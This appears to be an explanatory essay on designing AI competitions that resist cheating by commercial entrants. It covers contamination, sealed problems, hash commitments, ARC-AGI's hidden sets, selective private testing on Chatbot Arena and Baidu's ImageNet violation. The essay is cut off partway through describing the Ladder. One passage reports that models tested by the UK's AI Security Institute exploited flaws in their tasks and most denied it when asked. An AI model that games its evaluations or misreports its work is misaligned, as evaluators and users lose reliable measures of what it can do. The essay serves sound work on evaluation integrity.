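# Designing cheat-resistant AI competitions when entrants have strong commercial incentives

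## What AI competitions are and how entrants cheat in them

An AI competition is a contest in which the entrants, which are companies, laboratories and other teams, set computer systems to work on the same problems. An organiser chooses the problems, runs the contest and ranks the results. Chess programs were already playing each other in a New York tournament in 1970, long before the current industry existed. Companies that sell AI systems now put them through mathematics olympiads and onto public rankings, and a high score helps them sell. Because this gives companies a reason to want a better score than their system has earned, anyone who reads the score has reason to ask how the company got it.

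Most entries consist of a model, often with other software around it. A model is a program that gets its abilities from examples instead of hand-written rules. The examples are its training data, which for a large language model include a good part of the public internet. A test set is a collection of problems that evaluators keep out of the training data, so that a good score shows the model can solve problems it was not trained on. Sometimes test problems, their answers or close variants get into the training data anyway. This is called contamination, and a contaminated model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. An endpoint is a network address where outsiders can send questions to a model and receive its replies. The model stays on the company's computers, so an organiser who tests through an endpoint can see the answers but not what produced them.

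### The main kinds of contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each and asks for full proofs. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score, and their announcements set off a dispute over grading and timing. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored all 42 points a year later. Huawei reported a perfect score the same week. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and had to return answers by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention and that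 the IMO's organisers graded the answers.

In a prize competition on Kaggle, Google's competition platform, a sponsor posts a task and a prize, and independent teams submit their work before a closing date. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kaggle can run submitted models on isolated machines with no network access, against data that no entrant has seen. One of its examples is the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The organisers freeze each entry for three months, then test it on bugs that programmers reported during that time.

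A public leaderboard is a ranking with no closing date. Some leaderboards score models on a fixed test set. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model has to fix faults or make changes that users of open-source software have requested on GitHub, and each project's own tests check the model's code. Other leaderboards use votes. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two models and ranks the models by which answers visitors prefer.

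When two chess engines or two language models play a game against each other, each move gives the opponent a problem to solve, so the organisers need no answer key and have no problems to write or keep secret. Leaked questions matter less in these games than outside help and undeclared hardware.

### What a win is worth

Axiom Math, a start-up that builds theorem-proving systems, raised $64 million in October 2025. In December its system attempted the Putnam, a university mathematics contest. In March 2026 the company announced another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Sacra's *Axiom Math* reports that the valuation had risen fivefold since October and that the company had no revenue. The Putnam result cannot account for all of that rise, since Axiom had also worked on research problems, but investors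 have little besides such demonstrations by which to judge a company without sales.

Leaderboard rankings also have commercial value. According to TechCrunch (2026), Arena's ranking influences funding, product launches and publicity. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model. A win presumably helps with recruiting as well, though that benefit is harder to price. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports of firms spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on a single reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. Whether cheating for such rewards is worthwhile also depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty.

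### Ways to gain an unearned score

An entrant's score can exceed what its system deserves in eight main ways:

- Seeing the problems early: someone on the entrant's side reads them before the contest, through a leak, a careless organiser or an insider.
- Training on them: the problems, or paraphrases of them, go into the model's training data.
- Entering many versions and reporting the best: with enough tries luck alone lifts the top score, and researchers documented the practice on Chatbot Arena in 2025.
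- Human help during the run: a mathematician drops a hint, or picks the one good proof out of ten.
- Undeclared tools or compute: the system searches the web, or uses far more hardware than the rules allow.
- Swapping the model: a stronger model answers at the endpoint in place of the one the company entered.
- Influencing the graders: the entrant pays, employs or funds the people who mark the answers or run the contest.
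- Exploiting the scoring unprompted: the system finds a flaw in the test and uses it, though nobody told it to.

Entrants can see the answers early without stealing them. In a Kaggle contest on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers processed the data files in order of their correct label and forgot to reset the timestamps, so competitors could work out the answers from the file dates. In another contest, on predicting earthquakes, a published research paper described the hidden test data, and a few teams found the paper and used it. Sculley and colleagues describe both as mistakes by competent organisers.

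Unlike the other items on the list, unprompted exploitation can happen without any person intending it. It is also common. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

### Cheating, accident and misleading truth

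Deliberate cheating means that an entrant knowingly breaks a contest rule to raise its score. Accidental contamination raises the score just as much, but nobody intends it. A third category is reporting that breaks no rule and contains no false number but still misleads readers, as when a company publishes only the tests on which its model did well. Wohnig and colleagues observe that much of what inflates scores, including unlimited submissions and selective reporting, often falls within the field's current norms. Two cases from the past year show how these categories overlap.

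In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model that it presented as a leader on English and German benchmarks. The consortium had disclosed its training data, and outsiders found that the data included rephrased test questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in English and machine-translated German. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026), the consortium had meant to include only rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, to teach the model what tests look like. The consortium traced the error to a quirk in how Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts GPQA, and documented the incident in a new version of its technical report.

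The GPQA questions got into the training data by accident, but the effect is the same as training on the test on purpose, since the GPQA score no longer measures what the model can work out for itself. The planned training on practice questions from 25 benchmarks also affects scores, because the model will probably do better on those benchmarks than on equally hard questions from elsewhere. This is closer to exam coaching than to theft, but it still lifts the scores above the model's ability. The case came to light only because the consortium had opened its data. If a company with private training data had made the same mistake, outsiders could not have searched the files or judged whether someone had put the questions there deliberately.

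The other case is Axiom Math's result on the Putnam, which has twelve problems worth ten points each. The company's own record, *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, states that its system had solved eight problems when the contest ended on 6 December and solved the other four over the following days, and it marks the late solutions with an asterisk. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points. In an interview with Thought Economics, chief executive Carina Hong gave the score as 90 and compared it with the scores of about 4,000 human contestants. By the time of the funding announcement, TBPN Digest's *Axiom Math raises $200M to build mathematical superintelligence using formal verification* (2026), a summary of another interview with her, gave the company's score as "a perfect 120".

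It is hard to call this cheating. The score went from 80 to 120 without anyone having to break a rule, the record is public and candid, and the qualification may have been lost only in the digest. But the human contestants had to stop writing when time ran out, and someone who sees only the perfect score will believe that Axiom's system did the same work under the same limit.

Organisers cannot see an entrant's intent, but they can void a tainted score whatever the motive and punish entrants only when intent is proven. They can also publish the official score themselves, along with the time limit, so that readers can check any more flattering score against it.

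### What a credible result needs

A competition result deserves belief if it measures ability, if it is comparable across entrants, and if outsiders can check it.

Both cheating and badly built tests can make a score a poor measure of ability. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that its score rises without any gain in the skill. Badly built tests can do similar damage even when no one cheats. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. It gave three reasons: some tests rejected correct answers over unstated details such as a function's name, others checked for behaviour the task had never mentioned, and the tasks had been public long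 enough for models to learn them. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July after an audit found about 30% of the public tasks broken. By then, Ganhotra notes, the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a score of 80.3% must include credit for some broken ones.

A benchmark can compare models unfairly even when every question is good. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that can each solve half of all the tasks in some field. If the organiser keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second 0%. They see a version of this problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions whose organisers kept only those that five chosen models had failed, which puts the five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. For the fairest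 comparison, Wohnig and colleagues propose writing the tests before the models come out, testing all the models at once on the same secret items, and then discarding the items. They concede that this demands a lot of the question writers and makes it harder to compare results between rounds.

The most common weakness of commercial results is that outsiders cannot properly check them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", where the trail would state how people reviewed the test, what they removed, which hidden requirements the grading assumes and what anyone did to prevent leaks. Unofficial runs are also hard to check. InternetUA reported that after the 2026 olympiad Deedy Das, a partner at the investment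 firm Menlo Ventures, announced on LinkedIn that four models had scored 42 out of 42 on its questions. One of the four came from Axiom, and Chowdhry, in *Axiom*, names Menlo as the lead investor in the company's $200 million round. The score may well be right, but readers have to rely on the word of someone whose firm invested in one of the entrants.

### Are competitions the most rigorous test?

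Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions come closer to these standards than any other form of AI evaluation, and that the field should treat them as its "gold standard". Researchers used to test machine learning models by drawing training and test examples at random from one pool, so success on the test examples predicted success on more of the same. This method suits large language models poorly, because they are trained on so much text that nobody can say with confidence which examples are new to them, and because people want to know how they perform on problems unlike any in their training data. The test therefore has to be new, and it stops being new once it leaks. Their rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model.

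A competition can satisfy that rule, unlike a fixed public benchmark, because all the entrants receive the new problems at the same time and the next contest uses different ones. In the strongest designs, nobody knows the answers while the teams are building their systems. One contest, CAFA 5, asked 1,625 teams to predict protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later as biologists published their findings. Nobody can later rerun such a test on equal terms, but the paper puts resistance to leaks above repeatability when the two conflict.

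The argument is sound for the contests it grew out of but applies less well to companies with a product to sell. Kaggle's protection depends on entrants handing over their models, whereas the owners of the leading commercial models usually offer an endpoint, and the paper's own rule counts any question sent to an endpoint as leaked. The paper acknowledges that testing through an endpoint means trusting the provider not to store the questions or change its policy later. It also reports that Kaggle competitors often care more about recognition for sharing useful work than about the prize, and that the median featured contest drew 1,400 forum messages in a year. This discussion helps expose leaks quickly, but a company whose valuation depends on the result has little reason to explain its methods to rivals.

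The paper discloses that its eleven authors did the work at Kaggle, which belongs to Google, and that Google enters models in these contests. This interest does not make the reasoning wrong, and Wohnig and colleagues, most of them at universities, reach a similar view of static benchmarks. But they want evaluation to be "robust by construction rather than reliant on courtesy or goodwill", with secret questions and a sealed, monitored run for every model. The claim that competitions are a gold standard is strongest where the organiser runs the entries on machines it controls. An olympiad that sends companies the problems and receives answers back has fresh questions and expert graders, but it still has to trust what entrants say about how they produced those answers.

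## Keeping the problems secret until the contest

A sealed problem is one that the organiser hides from entrants until their systems have to answer it. Sealing stops entrants from reading the problems early or training on them, but it doesn't stop them from using human helpers or swapping models. The organiser also has to keep the problems secret for months, because somebody has to write, check and edit each one long before the contest opens.

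### From first draft to publication

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, set out a plan for a sealed contest between language models. It begins with a public call, open for four to six weeks, for tasks that are hard for these models. Each proposal runs to a page or two and gives the task, the scoring method, the source of the data and a reason to think the data are new to the models. People who propose tasks may not enter models in the same round. A committee then spends about four weeks choosing, polishing and sealing the tasks. Entrants have another four to six weeks to submit their systems, and the organisers freeze every entry before any system receives a question. The run takes a week or two on a single harness, the software that gives the problems to each system, enforces the limits and records the answers. Within a month of the results, the organisers publish the tasks, the scoring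 code and the harness. On this timetable, someone who submits a task on the first day must keep it secret for three or four months.

Most contests with hidden questions announce what kind of question to expect. Cruz and Aji would hide that too, so that entrants would not know whether to prepare for data extraction, reasoning or something else. Entrants would get only a syllabus covering the form of inputs and outputs, the limits on time and length, any permitted tools, and how the scores combine. In the sample syllabus, a system has 30 seconds per question and may return at most 1,000 characters. A mathematics olympiad cannot go this far, since everyone knows the subject, but its organisers can at least avoid repeating last year's types of problem.

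Before sealing a task, the committee must check whether anything similar has been published. Software can flag questions that share long runs of words with published text, but it is much worse at spotting paraphrases and translations, which is how GPQA questions got into the training data of Soofi S. Organisers also need to search their own copy of the web, because typing a sealed question into a search engine reveals it to another company. For the same reason, ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, does not let the models it tests search the web.

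Two problems can also share an idea without sharing any words. The foundation's technical report on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a check for this. The designers look for one program that solves two different puzzles, and they treat the puzzles as too similar if that program is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The check only works for puzzles that a short program can solve, so it would not help with olympiad proofs.

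Cruz and Aji propose letting only a small committee see the tasks once they are sealed. They would also have separate groups set the rules, choose the tasks, run the harness and write the report, so that nobody controls the whole process. Fewer people could then leak a problem, though any one of them still could. Cruz and Aji report no trial of the plan.

### Proving that nobody changed the problems

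Entrants also need protection from the organiser. While the problems are hidden, an organiser could wait for the answers and then quietly drop a question that a favoured company got wrong. A cryptographic commitment exposes this. It relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives a hash beginning 185f8db3.

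Suppose an organiser has six problems ready for a contest on 10 July.

1. On 1 June the organiser puts the problems and the marking scheme into one file, encrypts it with a long random key, and posts the hash of the encrypted file in several public places.
2. On 10 July the systems receive the problems and answer them.
3. After the contest the organiser publishes the encrypted file and the key.
4. Anyone can now compute the file's hash and compare it with the one from 1 June. If they match, it is the same file. The key opens it, and the reader can check its contents against the problems that the systems received.

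The encryption matters because short or predictable text is easy to guess from its hash. If the organiser posted the bare hash of an answer known to be a whole number below 1,000, an entrant could hash every candidate and see which one matched. With some common ciphers, a dishonest organiser can also prepare one encrypted file that opens to two different sets of problems under two different keys. Posting a hash of the key on 1 June prevents this.

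A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since 1 June, but not that nobody leaked it. The hash would still match if an organiser had emailed the problems to a friendly company on 2 June, or had chosen the six problems because they suited that company's model. The hash is also no evidence that the problems are new or that the official answers are right.

### A question bank that keeps changing

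Wohnig and colleagues use commitments in PeerBench, their design for a test with no closing date. Contributors write private tests and commit to the questions and the scoring program, so they cannot alter the marking once they have seen the models' answers. In each round the platform replaces a fixed share of its questions. It publishes the retired questions with the models' answers and never counts them towards a later score.

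Until a test retires, the public cannot judge its quality, so at least three reviewers look at random parts of it and rate it from −1 to 2. The test's weight in the ranking is then

weight = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100)),

where q is the average rating and r is the contributor's reputation score. The formula is provisional, and it is generous to established contributors. A test with an average rating of zero still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author's reputation is 200 or more, against a maximum of 2. A well-regarded author could therefore get poor or slanted questions into the ranking while they were still secret.

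Renewing the bank limits the damage from a leak, but slowly. The prototype scores each new model on arrival, using the current questions. If the same company entered an earlier model, the company's endpoint has already received many of them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect the score to become fair once all the older questions have been replaced. If a fifth of the bank changed each round, that would take at least five rounds, and by then the company may have moved on to its next model. Their fairer alternative, testing every model at once, would use up questions faster.

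PeerBench also gives secrets to many more people than a small committee would. Its designers say that entrants cannot train on the questions "if the validator [the contributor who wrote them] behaves honestly". The hashes would not reveal that a contributor had sold questions to one company. The designers hope that the scores would, because the company's model would do worse on everyone else's tests. Contributors would also risk losing a deposit.

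### Why a secret set wears out

Truong, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, observe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that human candidates forget most of an exam paper. A company, however, can keep every question that reaches its endpoint, so Sculley and colleagues count such questions as leaked. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to cheat, since it may keep logs to investigate faults or misuse and later use them in training.

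ARC Prize handles this by dividing its puzzles according to who gets to see them. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games that come without instructions. Its 135 games fall into three sets:

| Set | Games | Who receives them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Showing what the games are like |
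| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose endpoints ARC Prize tests | Verified leaderboard |
| Private | 55 | A few trusted partners | Prize contest on Kaggle |

ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes only the private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

ARC Prize currently requires every company whose model it tests to agree to retain no data from the run. It concedes that some questions may leak anyway, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. For its verified leaderboard, it accepts commercial endpoints only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that many customers has less reason to tune its model to one test.

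The Kaggle contest has stricter rules. Entries run without internet access, and teams must publish their code before ARC Prize tells them their official private scores. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, ARC Prize ranks teams on the semi-private set during the contest and uses the private set to determine the winners.

The retention rule has already kept a result off the leaderboard. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on terms that required it to retain data, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The refusal was consistent with the policy, but when a company does promise to delete the questions, ARC Prize still has to trust that it will.

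ARC Prize also checks for gradual leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. In ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so models should do better on them. If that lead shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may be reaching the training data. This check only works if the organiser knows which set is harder, and the foundation's documents disagree about ARC-AGI-3. The technical report says the public games are easier, while the current policy says they are harder, predicts higher scores on the semi-private set, and accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points. If the policy is right, a leak would widen a gap that ARC Prize already expects. Outsiders cannot check which document is right because they cannot see the semi-private games.

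A hidden set can lose its value even if no question leaks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company can have a model invent puzzles in the known format, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the hidden set is truly unfamiliar. The benchmark's designers believe this happened to its first two versions, deliberately or not. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC-AGI does, although the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI material, but the public tasks use the same colours, so this does not show that it had seen the hidden ones.

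For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones, but scores still rose quickly. The best model at release scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in September, from a run that cost $26,000, above the current limit of $10,000. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

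Practice on the format may explain some of this. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a different private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation, because offline entries improved too. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Those teams could not have collected the private questions through an endpoint, but they could have practised on imitations. Cruz and Aji propose hiding the type of task, which would make such practice much harder.

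### Small sets and what they can measure

Good secret problems are expensive to make. To produce 135 games, ARC Prize set up its own studio, wrote a game engine and held test sessions three days a week in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

Problems are much easier to produce when a program can generate them. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a forum thread on the contest platform AIcrowd, an organiser explains that prizes will be awarded using new, randomly generated neural networks. The organisers keep the random seeds secret and can make as many networks as they need to separate close entries. By contrast, each of the olympiad's six problems needs a new idea.

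With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. If a system can solve a share p of all the questions an organiser might ask, its score on n randomly chosen questions will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that can solve half of them, the difference is about 20 percentage points on six questions, 7 on 55 and 5 on 120. Even 120 tasks may be too few for some of ARC Prize's checks. Before it verifies an outside team's ARC-AGI-2 score, the foundation wants the public and semi-private results to agree within three points. Unless the two sets are very closely matched, an honest entry could fail that check by chance.

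The 2025 mathematics olympiad had fresh problems but still revealed little about AI systems' ability, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Epoch AI is a research group that has its own mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five problems, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and failed the sixth, rated 50. Most years have two hard problems, but this one had no moderately hard problems rated between 25 and 50, so a system whose limit was 25 and one whose limit was 45 would both have scored 35 points out of 42.

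Earlier results had already shown more than that. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and in 2024 its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI does see an advance in reliability, since each company's system got five proofs right with one submission per problem and no logical gaps. But five proofs are weak evidence even of that, because a system that fails one such problem in five would still get all five right about a third of the time.

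Cruz and Aji suggest a first contest with five to ten tasks and 100 to 500 questions in each. That would measure performance on each task quite precisely, but the overall ranking could still depend on which few tasks the committee picked. They recommend requiring the committee to cover several distinct abilities and reporting each task's score separately. Both would help, though separate scores also make selective reporting easier.

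### Checking a test that nobody can see

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they cannot read, and those mistakes can decide a ranking. Cruz and Aji cite work by Vendrow and colleagues, who were able to correct GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it was public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

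Cruz and Aji propose making the secrecy temporary. Once the tasks are public, anyone can look for wrong answers, rerun the scoring and search for earlier copies of the questions. This approach suits an annual contest well. Its main weakness is that the winner may have spent weeks advertising the result before anyone finds an error. An organiser could reduce that problem by calling the ranking provisional until outsiders have had time to examine the questions.

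Questions also can't be reused once they are published, so an organiser who wants to reuse a test has to keep it secret and ask for more trust. NIST, the US standards institute, often keeps the data from its face recognition tests secret even after reporting the results. Truong and colleagues attribute NIST's credibility to its published methods and its lack of a commercial stake in who wins. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards under the name SEAL, is in a weaker position because it also sells training data to model developers, and outsiders cannot check whether that data resembles its tests.

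Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private but publishing its design, meaning the ability the organisers want to measure and the evidence that the test measures it. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, the American college admissions exam. It keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The organisers of an AI competition could likewise publish its design without revealing any problems.

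Truong and colleagues also count the formula that combines the marks as content to be kept secret, whereas Cruz and Aji would announce it before the contest. They argue that the fixed, public formula of Chatbot Arena gave companies something to aim at, and they cite economic models in which people spread their effort more widely when they do not know how much each measure will count. But an organiser with a secret formula could choose the weights after seeing which company they favour. To prevent this, the organiser can commit to the weights by fixing them before the contest, posting their hash beside that of the problems, and revealing the weights and problems afterwards. Entrants would compete without knowing exactly how their marks will combine, but they could check afterwards that nobody had adjusted the formula to suit the result.

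## Fixing the entry in advance and limiting attempts

Secret problems do not protect against an entrant who tries many versions of a system and shows only the best result. Each version's score includes some luck, so the highest of several is usually a lucky one.

Suppose a company enters 27 versions of its model, and each can solve 70% of the questions an organiser might ask. On a test of about 900 questions, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, which is roughly how far chance moves a version's score from 70%. The best of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above 70%, so a company that reports its best score can expect to report about 73%, even though none of its versions is better than 70%.

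| Equally able versions tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. If all 27 take the same test, questions that suit one will often suit the others, and picking the best one doesn't benefit from luck they all share. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 1.5 points, which could still decide a close contest.

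### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under codenames and gives the scores only to the company. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much companies did this. They combined records of about two million battles (Arena's paired comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers. Because Arena's released data left out the private models, they also wrote a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

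They used the replies to trace 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for questions about images. They traced ten to Google and seven to Amazon, and found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it and they could not identify the maker of 14 models. Meta's launch also fell within those three months, so other companies may test as heavily before their own launches.

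Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the operator, which was then called LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly called the difference ordinary noise. But a company that can keep the higher score and drop the lower one can use that noise to get a better rank.

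The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 different versions and keeping the best one gains a company about 50 points, enough to win 57% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. LMArena's simulation gave about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Much of the gap comes from what each side counts. LMArena simulated identical versions, so its 11 points come purely from luck, and the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a fairly similar 18 points for that case. The 50 points also include real differences between versions. LMArena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that these differences are no problem because helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

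That argument is fair when a company is deciding what to release, but it is a weaker defence of the public ranking, where readers compare the best of one company's 27 versions with another's only version. The "best" version is also just the one Arena's voters preferred. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the operator said Meta should have made clearer that its listed Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. The operator then added the version Meta had released for download. Willison also complained that the operator's first replies to the paper did not address hidden scores.

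LMArena's best point is that the effect of luck on a model's score fades as new votes arrive after the model's release. If the old votes still count, the effect fades gradually. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 lucky ones leaves three-fifths of it in the score. An annual olympiad has no later votes to dilute a lucky result.

Since then, the operator has changed its labels more than its limits on testing. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader "preliminary" tag from September 2025, for any model that a company tests anonymously and then releases. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required companies that give the public early access through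 Arena to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the rules in force in late October 2026, still allows companies to test several private versions and states no maximum. A company can withdraw a private model during testing, but a public model must be tested to the end. The changelog lists no later cap, and Arena's *FAQ* says a codenamed model's score joins the public leaderboard only if the company releases that model. Readers therefore still cannot see how many attempts a company made before publishing a score.

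### Baidu's extra accounts

The ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, let entrants send at most two sets of answers a week to its test server. In 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015).

On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that someone had alerted it to a group using several accounts to get round the submission limit. On 2 June, it named Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November and 13 May, when the rule allowed about 48. More than 40 of those submissions came within five days in March. Neither notice attributes the discovery to an automatic check, though anyone comparing accounts would have noticed such a burst.

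SlashGear's *Baidu team banned from AI competition after breaking rules* explains that the extra attempts could let the team choose between similar systems by their test results or use those results to guide its research. The test had 100,000 images, so the standard error at this error rate was about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, independent submissions would score about 0.18 points better than its true accuracy, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Luck alone probably gave Baidu less than that, because one team's submissions share many errors, but using the results to guide research could have given it more.

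The organisers asked the team not to take part for 12 months. According to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*, Baidu's inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company fired Ren Wu, lead author of the paper on the system. Wu told AIwire (2015) that his team had broken no rules.

### Freezing, registering and publishing

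The entrant must fix everything that affects the answers before the organiser reveals the problems. That includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its instructions, tools and settings, and the method for choosing a final answer if it produces several. If the entrant hands over the files, the organiser can store them or publish their hash. For a model behind an endpoint, Cruz and Aji would accept a commitment to a named version, but the organiser has to trust that commitment unless it can check which model is answering.

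An entrant who can rerun a frozen system still gets several tries. Cruz and Aji suggest allowing one retry, and only after a temporary technical failure. Because many models give different answers each time, Cruz and Aji would also require either settings that remove the randomness or a fixed number of runs and a fixed way of combining the results. If the organisers found a fault in the scoring, they would correct it and rerun every entry.

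A company could still freeze 27 entries, so Singh and colleagues propose a strict public cap on private versions, such as three at a time. The best of three equally able versions still gains 1.3 points in the example above, and a company could test one batch of three after another unless the cap covers the whole launch.

Allowing each organisation one registered entry is simpler and fairer, but it does not remove luck from the winning score. If 27 equally able companies each enter once, the winner's score will still be about three points too high on average, though each company was equally likely to benefit.

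The organiser can also publish every registered result, including the failures. Singh and colleagues want all scores to be permanent, with no retractions. A reader who learns that a score of 73% was the best of 27, and that the 27 averaged 70%, can discount it. This works only if the organiser lists the entries before the run and marks any that drop out as withdrawn. Companies have a legitimate reason to hide unreleased products, so the organiser can list these under codenames until launch and then attach the earlier scores to the company's name.

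Kaggle contests limit the harm from repeated attempts in the same way as the ARC-AGI-2 contest, with one hidden set for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a photograph-judging contest that used 3,600 of its 12,000 test items for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final one. Competitors can then learn from the public scores without learning anything about the questions that decide the prize. But if the final ranking counts the best of all a team's submissions, a team can again gain by luck from making many attempts, so each team should have to name its final entry before it sees any score on the final set.

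Some evidence suggests that repeated attempts do less harm than one might fear. Sculley and colleagues cite Roelofs and colleagues, who found that public Kaggle rankings predicted the private ones remarkably well, even with thousands of teams. This is reassuring about typical contests, but it is weaker evidence about a company that sets out to exploit the scores.

### The Ladder

An entrant can extract hidden answers from scores alone. For example, on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, an entrant with no ability could submit 200 lists of random guesses, keep the lists that scored above half, and answer each question by majority vote among them. The combined list would get about 55% on those questions but still only 50% on any others. Blum and Hardt call this a boosting attack, and it works because every small change in the score reveals something about the answers.

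Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
2. The entrant submits answers, and the organiser privately computes the error rate.
3. If the new rate is more than one step below the displayed rate, the organiser displays the new one, rounded to the nearest step.
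4. Otherwise the organiser displays the old rate again.

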